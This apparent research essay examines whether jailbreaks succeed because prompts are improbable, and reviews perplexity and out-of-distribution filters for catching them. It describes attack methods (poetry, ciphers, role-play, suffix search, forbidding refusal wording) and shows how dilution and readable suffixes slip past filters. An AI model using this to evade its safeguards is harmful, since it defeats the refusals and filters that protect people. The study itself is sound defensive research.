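# Do unusual inputs explain jailbreaks, and can input statistics detect them?

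## The claim, and what it means for an input to be unusual

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to help with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary readable prose, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. Others use ciphers, rare languages or strings of apparent gibberish. One common explanation for all of them is that the text is unusual and safety training dealt mostly with usual text, so the model fails to refuse. If this is right, a filter could stop jailbreaks by blocking the most improbable prompts, since a language model assigns a probability to any text it processes.

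*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2025) reported that hand-written poems drew harmful help from 25 leading models 62% of the time. The paper came from Icaro Lab, a research group of the Italian company DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome. Matthew Gault of WIRED published the lab's explanation on 28 November 2025. The lab told him that poetry consists of "low-probability sequences" and that adversarial suffixes (usually unreadable strings that an automated search finds and an attacker appends to a request) are a kind of involuntary poetry. It also compared a poet to a model running at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model pick less likely words more often. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) reproduces the comparison: the poet "systematically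 chooses low-probability options, unexpected words, unusual images, fragmented syntax".

Gault reasonably took this to mean that the lab did not know the cause. The poetry paper lists among its limitations that it did not identify the mechanism or determine whether figurative language, metre, odd vocabulary or narrative framing was responsible. Federico Pierucci, a co-author, repeated the point in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), where he qualified his comparison of suffixes to poetry with "perhaps".

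Some news coverage dropped the hedge. In *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*, Farrant (2025) wrote for Euronews that models filter harmful content by predicting the next word, and that poetry makes those predictions less reliable. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* gave much the same account. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) had already argued that rewording a harmful request obscurely makes it harder for a model to recognise as harmful.

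### Refusal, and how researchers score it

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. Developers first train the model on a large body of text so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model to continue text but does not teach it to decline requests.

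Models learn to refuse in later training. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer; and constitutional training, which draws the feedback from written principles. All three show the model example prompts and responses, along with some signal of which behaviour the developer wants. Farrant's version wrongly treats next-word prediction as a safety filter that poetry disrupts. It is still an open question how far refusal generalises beyond the training examples.

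The standard score for a jailbreak is its attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that a judge counts as having obtained harmful help}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or, most often now, another language model. Bisconti and colleagues used three open models and counted a response as unsafe when at least two labeled it unsafe. They checked these results against 2,100 human labels on 600 outputs. Their rubric counted a response as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it contained no usable instructions. Other judges have stricter criteria for success, so the same answer can count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

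Judges also make mistakes, and the overall attack success rate can hide them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automatic judges on responses that people had already labelled. One test set held 330 non-refusals from a single model, of which people counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. The reported scores imply that the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite, counted about 85 successes. About 30 of those were failures by the human labels, and the judge missed 18 real successes. Its attack success rate would have been 26%, close to the 22% from the human labels, even though it was often wrong about which attacks worked.

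The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies sample one response per prompt while others draw many and score the best one. An attack that works on 10% of single tries has about an 88% chance of working at least once in twenty independent tries. Comparisons within one study, with the same judge and the same number of tries, are therefore far more useful than comparisons between studies.

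A detector needs a different score, because it acts on prompts that come from ordinary users too:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate prompts that the detector flags}}{\text{all legitimate prompts}}$$

A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so a detector's catch rate means little without its false-positive rate. Judges also produce false positives when they count failed attacks as successes, but those errors inflate the attack success rate and are unrelated to whether a filter blocks users' prompts.

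### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it in its context:

$$s(t_i) = -\ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and the value climbs without limit as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(t_i)\right)$$

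Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, which average 1.15. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 3.2, so the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had to pick among three equally likely tokens. If only the last probability changes, from 0.8 to 0.0001, that token's surprisal rises to 9.21, the average to 3.40, and the perplexity to about 30.

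A perplexity filter flags a prompt when its perplexity exceeds a threshold. The filter can miss an unusual token in a long prompt because perplexity depends on the average surprisal of all the tokens. If the same token with probability 0.0001 appears in a 100-token text whose other 99 tokens have an average surprisal of 1.15, the perplexity is about 3.4, only slightly above the 3.2 of a text without an unusual token. Some filters therefore score each piece of a prompt separately and use the highest score.

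Perplexity also depends on which model computes it, and that model need not be the one under attack. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats prompts with a perplexity below 150 on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, as linguistically natural. There is no reason to expect the same threshold to apply to a newer model, Finnish text, or computer code.

Perplexity only partly matches what a person would call strange. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) cites eye-tracking and self-paced reading studies in which surprisal predicts how long people take to read a word. But the paper found only moderate correlations between surprisal and people's ratings of metaphor novelty, and *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that word frequency predicts those ratings better than surprisal does. A poem may therefore be full of fresh images even if a model can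 predict its tokens fairly easily. Icaro Lab's account misses this distinction when it lists "unusual images" and "low-probability options" together as though they were the same.

The mismatch between how strange a prompt looks to a human reader and how unpredictable it is to a model is greater with ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured the perplexity of 28 kinds of jailbreak under Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The jailbreaks that added the most tokens tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.50), because the heaviest encodings turn letters into repetitive symbols, each easy to predict from the one before.

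### Three meanings of "unusual"

Discussions of jailbreaks often conflate several kinds of unusualness. In Queiroz's account of the poetry study, a poem uses low-probability words, which move the prompt into regions of the model's internal space where refusal is weak and safety training was sparse. These are three separate properties, and each is defined by comparing the prompt with something different.

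A prompt can be *improbable under a language model*, which is the property that perplexity measures and that Icaro Lab named. That probability depends on everything the model learned about text, mostly from pretraining.

A prompt can be *unlike the safety-training data*, the much smaller set of examples used to train the model to refuse. Researchers often call such a prompt "out-of-distribution", but the term is unclear unless they say which data they mean. Outsiders can rarely measure how much a prompt differs from the safety-training data, because the leading developers do not publish it.

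A prompt can also be *far from normal inputs in activation space*. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers treat a prompt's activations as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a detector can measure how far that point lies from the points of a reference set. Whoever builds the detector decides what counts as "normal" by choosing the reference set.

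Verse may be unlike a model's safety training data without being improbable. In Icaro Lab's next paper, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (January 2026), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues argue that poetry is abundant in pretraining text but scarce in the data used for alignment, their word for safety training. They don't count the poetry in either, so this is a plausible inference. If they are right, a model may predict verse quite well but lack practice at refusing requests written in it, a case of what researchers call mismatched generalisation. This differs from the explanation the lab gave WIRED, because it attributes the problem to safety training that neglected poems rather than to the poems' low probability under the model.

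An input can also be very improbable as text and still resemble examples from safety training. Adversarial suffixes can fit this description because, as DW notes, developers regularly test their models with them and use the results in training.

In activation space, a page of routine computer code could land far from the everyday English chat messages used to fit a detector, because the reference set contained nothing like it. Yet the page may have low perplexity, since code is often highly predictable, and safety training has probably covered coding requests because they are common. An attack can also manipulate a model's internal state without raising perplexity much. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that suffix attacks produce a sharp spike in perplexity at the suffix, whereas an attack guided by the model's internal state stays close to the perplexity of the original request. Even when an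 unusual style shows up in a model's internal state, it may not determine what the model does next. Sorokoletova and colleagues could tell poems from prose by a model's attention patterns almost without error, but could predict much less well which poems would succeed as jailbreaks.

These distinctions affect which way the prediction points. *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, models a successful attack as a manipulation that satisfies two conditions at once. Write $x$ for the original harmful input and $x'$ for the altered one, with $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ as margins:

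$$\text{dist}(x', D_{\text{pretraining}}) \le \text{dist}(x, D_{\text{pretraining}}) + \delta_1$$

$$\text{dist}(x', D_{\text{safety}}) \ge \text{dist}(x, D_{\text{safety}}) + \delta_2$$

The altered input must stay close enough to what the model learned in pretraining for the model to understand the request, while moving away from what safety training covered. On this view, being unusual relative to pretraining hurts the attacker, because a string too improbable for the model to understand may avoid a refusal but won't get useful help. This view and Icaro Lab's can both be true only if there is a middle range in which a prompt is odd enough to avoid refusal but ordinary enough for the model to understand.

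### Explaining jailbreaks and detecting them

"Jailbreaks work because they are unusual" is a claim about causes: make a given request more unusual, and the model becomes more likely to comply. "Unusual prompts are jailbreaks" is a claim about detection: a high score on some measure of unusualness picks out attacks from everything else that users send. Call a prompt strange if its perplexity exceeds the filter's threshold and fluent if it does not. The causal claim then requires that, for the same harmful request,

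$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{strange wording}) > P(\text{complies} \mid \text{fluent wording})$$

and that the improbability produces the difference, rather than something else that changed along with the wording. The detection claim concerns other quantities altogether. It requires that $P(\text{strange} \mid \text{jailbreak})$ be high and $P(\text{strange} \mid \text{legitimate prompt})$ be low.

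A hypothetical example shows how the causal claim could be true even if detection fails. Suppose attackers send 1,000 harmful requests, 100 in strange wording and 900 in fluent wording. The model complies with 60 of the strange requests and 180 of the fluent ones, so the success rate is 60% for strange wording and 20% for fluent wording. Even if we assume the strange wording caused this difference, a perfect filter for strangeness would miss 180 of the 240 successful jailbreaks. If many legitimate users also write strange text, the filter would wrongly flag them too.

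Adversarial suffixes illustrate the opposite case. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the search that produces them: a program tries replacement tokens at each position of the suffix, keeps the replacement that best serves the attack, and repeats. The basic search does not score readability, so the result is usually unreadable and a perplexity filter can catch it. But the program also discards many equally unreadable strings that do not work, so improbability alone cannot explain why the final suffix does. The paper also describes a later method that rewards readability during the search and produces suffixes that get past perplexity filters. For the original suffixes, then, gibberish may be a good marker of the attack without being the reason it succeeds.

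Sorting harmful requests by wording and outcome gives four groups, and the two claims make different predictions about them.

| Harmful requests | If unusualness causes success | If unusualness identifies attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strange and complied with | A larger share of strange requests than the complied-with share of fluent ones | The filter flags them, and this is where it earns its keep |
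| Strange and refused | A smaller share of strange requests than the refused share of fluent ones | The filter flags them too, though the model had already refused |
| Fluent and complied with | Few; almost none if unusualness is the main cause of jailbreaks | Few, because the filter misses every one |
| Fluent and refused | The usual fate of a fluent request | The filter misses them, at little cost |

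How to test the causal claim depends on how strongly it is stated. If unusualness is *the* reason jailbreaks work, then fluent requests should rarely obtain harmful help, and each well-documented kind of fluent jailbreak is evidence against the claim. If unusualness is only one thing that helps, fluent jailbreaks are consistent with the claim, and testing it requires comparing success rates. The strange prompts that the model refuses then deserve the closest look. If many of them are as strange as the successful ones and make the same requests, that would suggest that something other than strangeness explains the successes.

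The detection claim has no such weak version, because a filter either flags a successful jailbreak or lets it through. The claim also depends on legitimate prompts, which the table leaves out. A strange poem about autumn may get the same score as a strange poem about explosives.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit, provides data for the fluent rows. It ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds over 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, and the filter flagged none of them, though the jailbreak had succeeded in 346 (11.5%). The filter therefore doesn't work against attacks of this kind. The result also refutes the strong causal claim, since these jailbreaks worked without being improbable. It doesn't refute the weaker claim, because stranger versions of the same requests might succeed more than 11.5% of the time. The audit can't test that, since no prompt crossed any of the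 thresholds and there is no strange group for comparison.

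## Why rare text might escape refusal, and why probability can mislead

### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

The best theoretical reason to expect odd prompts to work is that a model learns language from far more varied text than developers use to teach it refusal. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this gap mismatched generalisation. When pretraining covered a kind of prompt but safety training did not, the model can follow the request but was not trained to refuse it in that form. Their main example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits. OpenAI's GPT-4 could read Base64, probably because it had learned it in pretraining, while safety training probably included few harmful requests written that way.

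In this theory, "unusual" means unusual relative to safety training. Wei and colleagues also count swapping a sensitive word for a synonym, or asking for the answer in JSON, a common data format, as mismatches. Neither prompt has to be improbable as language. But the model must still be able to understand the request, and *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* sets the same limit on how unusual a prompt can be.

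Their results show both conditions at work. They tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests and labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, which included responses from a model that had not understood the prompt. Four of the methods give the picture:

| Method | GPT-4 answered | GPT-4 unclear | Claude v1.3 answered | Claude v1.3 unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
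| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| Request in ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |

ROT13 looks as strange as Base64 to a human reader, but it mostly confused the models. Base64 was dangerous against a stronger model but useless against the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. 91% of that model's responses to Base64 were unclear, though it answered 97% of the requests in the role-play version.

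The prompt in the role-play row is fluent, and on GPT-4 it worked twice as often as Base64. It never worked on Anthropic's Claude, and Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same wrapper. Both models received identical wording, so the results most likely differed because of what each model's safety training had covered.

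Wei and colleagues proposed a second cause, competing objectives, which doesn't require unusual input. Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One such attack tells the model to open its answer with a phrase that would rarely precede a refusal. It worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting. Another attack forbids the usual wording of refusals. It worked on 25% of requests (8 of 32), but on none of the 32 when the researchers inverted the rules. The samples are small, but a prompt with inverted rules is presumably about as odd as the original, so the content of the instructions mattered more than their oddness.

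Later work mostly restates the two causes or finds them acting together. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them "a prominent hypothesis" and says it is still poorly understood why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually. But a combination can also add to the pressure on the model to be helpful, so its success doesn't show that the mismatch alone is responsible. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studied prompts that break off partway for the model to continue. Safety tuning on three kinds of incomplete prompt failed to protect against most other kinds and left the model more vulnerable to many of them. This is a failure to generalise, but the paper also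 cites a conflict of aims, since an abrupt refusal clashes with the model's habit of continuing a text coherently.

The most recent broad comparison, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), doesn't single out strange text as especially effective. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, with and without attacks. The most effective attacks included role-play, templates and wrapping a request in a structured format. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. They may have failed to decode the altered prompts, or they may have recognised the style of an attack and refused because of it. The benchmark can't separate these explanations from errors by its automatic judge, which flagged 38% of safe responses as unsafe. If the second explanation is right, unusual wording made those models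 more likely to refuse.

### Why automated search produces gibberish

The search that finds adversarial suffixes would return strange strings whether or not strangeness helped bypass refusal, because almost all possible strings are strange. The strangeness of these suffixes therefore does not show that it helps, even though they look like the clearest case of strange text bypassing refusal.

A rough count shows how lopsided the numbers are. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁰. Call a suffix natural if its perplexity is at most 150, the threshold that *One Leak Away* used for this model. Each natural suffix then has a probability of at least 1 in 150²⁰. Since the probabilities of all the suffixes sum to 1, there can be no more than 150²⁰ natural ones:

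$$\frac{\text{natural suffixes}}{\text{all suffixes}} \le \frac{150^{20}}{32{,}000^{20}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-47}$$

Suppose natural suffixes were a million times *more* likely to work than unnatural ones. A search that sampled suffixes uniformly at random and kept the successes would still find over 10⁴⁰ unnatural suffixes for every natural one, so their strangeness would not be evidence of why they worked.

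Real searches improve a string one token at a time and never try most of the possibilities, so they don't sample evenly. The conclusion still holds as long as the program's score ignores readability, because each change is far more likely to introduce an odd token than a natural one, and nothing moves the string back towards ordinary language.

Scrambling a prompt doesn't reliably jailbreak a model either. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes many random variations of a prompt and keeps any that succeed. The study made 100 variations of each of 400 prompts and sampled 300 responses to each variation from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Only 4.4% of the 12 million responses counted as successes under one judge, and 0.3% under a stricter one. But even under the stricter judge, 398 of the 400 prompts had at least one success, so an attacker who published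 only the successes would make random variation seem to work almost every time.

Despite this selection effect, strange strings might still be more likely to work than natural ones. We can't determine whether they are from the suffixes that attackers find. A direct test would take a request that succeeds with a particular suffix and replace that suffix with random strings of the same surprisal. If the random strings raised compliance nearly as much, strangeness would explain most of the suffix's effect. If they had no effect, the suffix would work because of the particular tokens that the search selected.

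Some researchers skip this test and assume that jailbreaks must be unusual. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust The Typical* that jailbreaks, including role-play, are out-of-distribution by definition because they "must deviate from natural language". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the successful fluent jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions*. Their detector instead measures how far a prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, is from those of about 40,000 harmless prompts. A plainly worded harmful request can be far from those prompts and still be natural language.

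### When foreign data look more probable

If some jailbreaks work because they are foreign to a particular body of data, a filter would need to recognise foreign inputs. The obvious method is to train a model on the familiar data and flag inputs to which it assigns low probability. This method can fail completely, as experiments on images have shown.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset in bits per dimension, the image counterpart of average surprisal, so a lower score means a more probable image. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. The model therefore assigned higher probability to pictures unlike anything in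 its training data than to pictures of the kind it had trained on. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and two other types of model showed the same pattern, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones much as a language model predicts tokens.

The effect ran in one direction only. A model trained on house numbers did not prefer the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the data: the two sets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around the average. A simple bell curve shows why that matters. If a model expects a variance of $\sigma^2$ and meets data with the same mean and a smaller variance $\tau^2$, the average log-likelihood of the new data is higher by

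$$\frac{\sigma^2 - \tau^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

in each dimension, and an image has thousands of dimensions. House numbers sit in the middle of the range that the photographs cover, where the model's density is highest. Images of a single flat colour scored better still, at 0.59 bits, and the researchers could raise the likelihood of any picture by making it greyer.

The most probable sequence can still be a sign that something has changed. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. But that happens only about once in 38,000 tries, because there are far more sequences with around 90 heads. A run of 100 heads is therefore good evidence that somebody has switched the coin.

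Information theorists call the sequences one should actually expect the typical set. A sequence belongs to it if its average surprisal is close to the model's entropy $H$, the average surprisal of text that the model itself generates:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(t_i) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

For the coin, $H$ is 0.33 per toss, while 100 heads in a row average 0.11. A detector built on this idea flags inputs that are too predictable as well as inputs that are too surprising. An ordinary perplexity filter sets only an upper limit, so it would pass a prompt that repeats one phrase for a page. The heaviest encodings in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* also have low perplexity, so they would be hard for it to catch.

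Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues turned the definition into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images and only about 1% of batches of familiar photographs. It caught only 42% of the house-number batches when they held two images each, which is discouraging for anyone who has to judge one prompt at a time. In other pairings, the familiar and foreign images had almost the same spread of likelihoods, so no test based on likelihood alone could have separated them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typicality may be hard to apply properly with limited data and imperfect models.

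Better models may not remove the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. For example, the density of the same incomes peaks at a different income on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one. This objection doesn't apply directly to text, because tokens are discrete and have probabilities rather than densities, but the typical-set problem does, as the coin example shows. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) finds that out-of-distribution data get a misleadingly high likelihood only when they are simpler than the training data. This makes repetitive and formulaic text the main concern for a prompt filter.

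### Comparing two probabilities

One repair is to ask how much more probable an input is under one model than under another. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat every input as a mixture of background, which many kinds of data share, and content specific to the familiar data. They train one model on the familiar data and a second on copies with some of the pixels or letters randomly changed, which destroys the specific content and leaves the general statistics. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

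$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels and a low score points to unfamiliar content.

Ren and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random foreign input as more foreign than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5. For a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, plain likelihood scored only 0.09, because the digits have more black background and black pixels are easy to predict. The ratio scored 0.99. When the foreign inputs were DNA from bacteria absent from the model's training data, the ratio improved the score less, from 0.63 to 0.76. Those bacteria were often close relatives of the familiar ones, so this test is probably closer to the task of a filter that must separate harmful prompts from harmless ones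 on the same subject.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled method and that likelihood alone is not a sound test. They argue that "foreign" has meaning only relative to a specified alternative, and that methods differ mainly in how they choose that alternative. For text, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare a pretrained language model with a version fine-tuned on the familiar data.

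The same idea suggests a better measure of mismatched generalisation than perplexity. A developer could train one model on the safety-training prompts and compare it with a model of general text:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{safety training}}(x)}{p_{\text{pretraining}}(x)}$$

A low value would mark text that is fairly common in pretraining but rare in safety training, which is where Wei and colleagues expect refusal to fail. But filtering on low values alone would work poorly, because there is little reason to include recipes or sonnets in safety training, so they would get low values too.

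### Shifts of style and shifts of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides text that differs from a model's training data into two kinds. In a background shift, the style or genre changes but the features that decide the label stay the same, as when a model trained on film reviews judges restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the meaning changes and the text belongs to a category the model never learned, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

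Arora and colleagues compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. The first was the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning on the familiar data. The second was the confidence of a classifier trained on the same data, which should be lower on unfamiliar text. They call the use of confidence the calibration approach and describe perplexity as a form of density estimation. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 style shifts. Confidence did better on both meaning shifts, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.60 on news topics and 0.89 against 0.75 on encyclopedia categories.

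The reason follows from what each detector measures. If style and meaning are independent, the probability of a text is a product:

$$p(x) = p(\text{meaning}) \times p(\text{style})$$

Perplexity depends on both style and meaning, so a large change in style can hide a change in meaning. A classifier only has to choose a label, and style doesn't depend on the label, so it cancels out. In practice style and meaning don't separate this cleanly, but the results mostly match the prediction.

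Perplexity is better at detecting unusual style than unusual meaning. A filter that uses it to screen prompts is therefore more likely to flag a harmless poem than a fluent harmful request, which differs from everyday requests in meaning rather than style.

Arora and colleagues also show that repetition can easily mislead a perplexity detector. One test set contained ordinary sentences with the phrase "and true is true" added five times. A person would notice the change at once, but the detector scored 0.20 and ranked the altered examples as more normal than the originals, because each repetition was easier to predict than the last.

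Classifier confidence is not an easy substitute for probability. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that a language model usually has no set of class labels, so many existing detectors don't transfer to it. A developer could train a separate classifier for prompts, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. A model that knows only cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Uncertainty about a prompt's category is also different from evidence that the prompt is harmful.

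### What theory leaves open

We can't predict from theory how far refusal will carry over to a new style. The experiments by Arora and colleagues include two cases with similar perplexity results but different outcomes. In the first, a classifier trained on film reviews was tested on reviews of local businesses. Perplexity distinguished the new reviews from the training data with an AUROC of 0.99, yet the classifier's accuracy stayed at 94%. In the second, a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was tested on a new dataset for roughly the same task. Perplexity distinguished the new text with an AUROC of 0.95, but accuracy fell from 90% to 68%. Unfamiliar text can therefore break a learned behaviour or leave it intact, and the perplexity score didn't predict which would happen.

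Refusal is learned too, and it may or may not carry over to requests in verse, Finnish or Base64. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models and training private. Without that access, the best available evidence comes from giving one model the same request in different forms, as researchers have done with translations and poems, and counting how often it complies.

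## Trials of perplexity filters on collected jailbreaks

### The first trial

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) introduced the perplexity filter as a defence against jailbreaks. The filter caught nearly every machine-generated suffix but none of the human-written jailbreaks, and later trials have mostly found the same.

They used published code to search for adversarial suffixes against Vicuna, an open model. Starting from 67 harmful requests, they generated 1,407 prompts with different suffixes. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4, and about 175,000 legitimate prompts from seven collections of questions, instructions, code searches and conversations. They then used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of every prompt.

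Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them scored above 200 after the researchers excluded those whose suffix was still the row of exclamation marks that the search starts with. But some legitimate prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, and the human-written jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text.

To choose a threshold, Alon and Kamfonas used the F2 score. It combines recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and it gives recall more weight:

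$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best single perplexity threshold was 997, and a threshold of 1,000 had an F2 score of 87%. A classifier trained on perplexity and the number of tokens scored 94%. It flagged 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but missed all 23 human-written ones. The F2 scores imply that it wrongly flagged about one of the roughly 26,000 legitimate test prompts.

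The high score depends on the mix of attacks. People wrote only 6% of the attacks in the test set. If they had written half, the same classifier would have caught 49% of the attacks.

Alon and Kamfonas also labelled prompts by intent, so a prompt counted as an attack whether or not it worked on any model. These labels make sense for spotting malicious users, but they don't show how many of the 355 flagged prompts would have obtained harmful help, so we can't work out what share of *successful* jailbreaks the classifier catches.

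### Dilution, windows and single tokens

Prompt length was a useful second feature largely because of how perplexity averages. If a prompt consists of a request of $n_r$ tokens followed by a suffix of $n_s$ tokens, its perplexity is a weighted geometric mean of the two parts:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{prompt}} = \text{PPL}_{\text{request}}^{\,n_r/(n_r+n_s)} \times \text{PPL}_{\text{suffix}}^{\,n_s/(n_r+n_s)}$$

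If a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 is added to a 15-token request with a perplexity of 50, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,030. With the same suffix and a longer request, also with a perplexity of 50, the prompt's perplexity falls to about 420 at 30 request tokens and about 120 at 100. Averaging alone can therefore make the perplexity of suffix attacks fall as they get longer, so the pattern needn't reflect anything about how the attack works.

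A classifier that also uses prompt length can correct for this, but it learns the correction from prompts that all combine a short request with a 20-token suffix. Short legitimate prompts have the opposite problem, because they contain few ordinary tokens to offset an unusual one. Many of the legitimate prompts with huge perplexities in the first trial were very short, so length helped the classifier let them through.

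In a longer prompt the suffix almost disappears from the score. Suppose 20 tokens at perplexity 5,000 follow 180 tokens at perplexity 20:

$$20^{0.9} \times 5000^{0.1} \approx 35$$

A threshold low enough to catch this prompt would also flag a lot of ordinary writing.

One remedy is to score the prompt in pieces. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a filter that splits a prompt into windows of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. In the example above, a window entirely within the suffix has a perplexity of about 5,000, however much text comes before it.

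They ran this filter and a whole-prompt filter on five open models of about 7 billion parameters, and each model scored the prompts itself. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filters pass all of those requests and flag only text with higher perplexity. The attack they tested adds adversarial suffixes to prompts, and at most 1% of these prompts got past either filter on any model.

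The filters also flagged harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model scored the prompts. Jain and colleagues thought it "untenable" to drop about one in ten harmless queries, and suggested that a high score should trigger further checks instead of a block.

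The trial's figures don't support the widely shared view that perplexity filters rarely flag legitimate inputs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites the trial and calls the filters appealing for their low false-positive rate, on the grounds that legitimate inputs "are rarely low-probability".

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that labels each token in a prompt as normal or adversarial. The detector uses the probability that a language model gives the token. It also considers the neighbouring tokens, because the tokens of an adversarial suffix sit next to each other. It can display the results as a heatmap over the text, showing which parts of the prompt look suspicious.

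A simple cost function shows why the neighbours matter. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the detector labels token $i$ adversarial and 0 if it labels it normal. A normal label costs the token's surprisal, an adversarial label costs a fixed amount $a$, and each change of label between neighbouring tokens costs $\lambda$:

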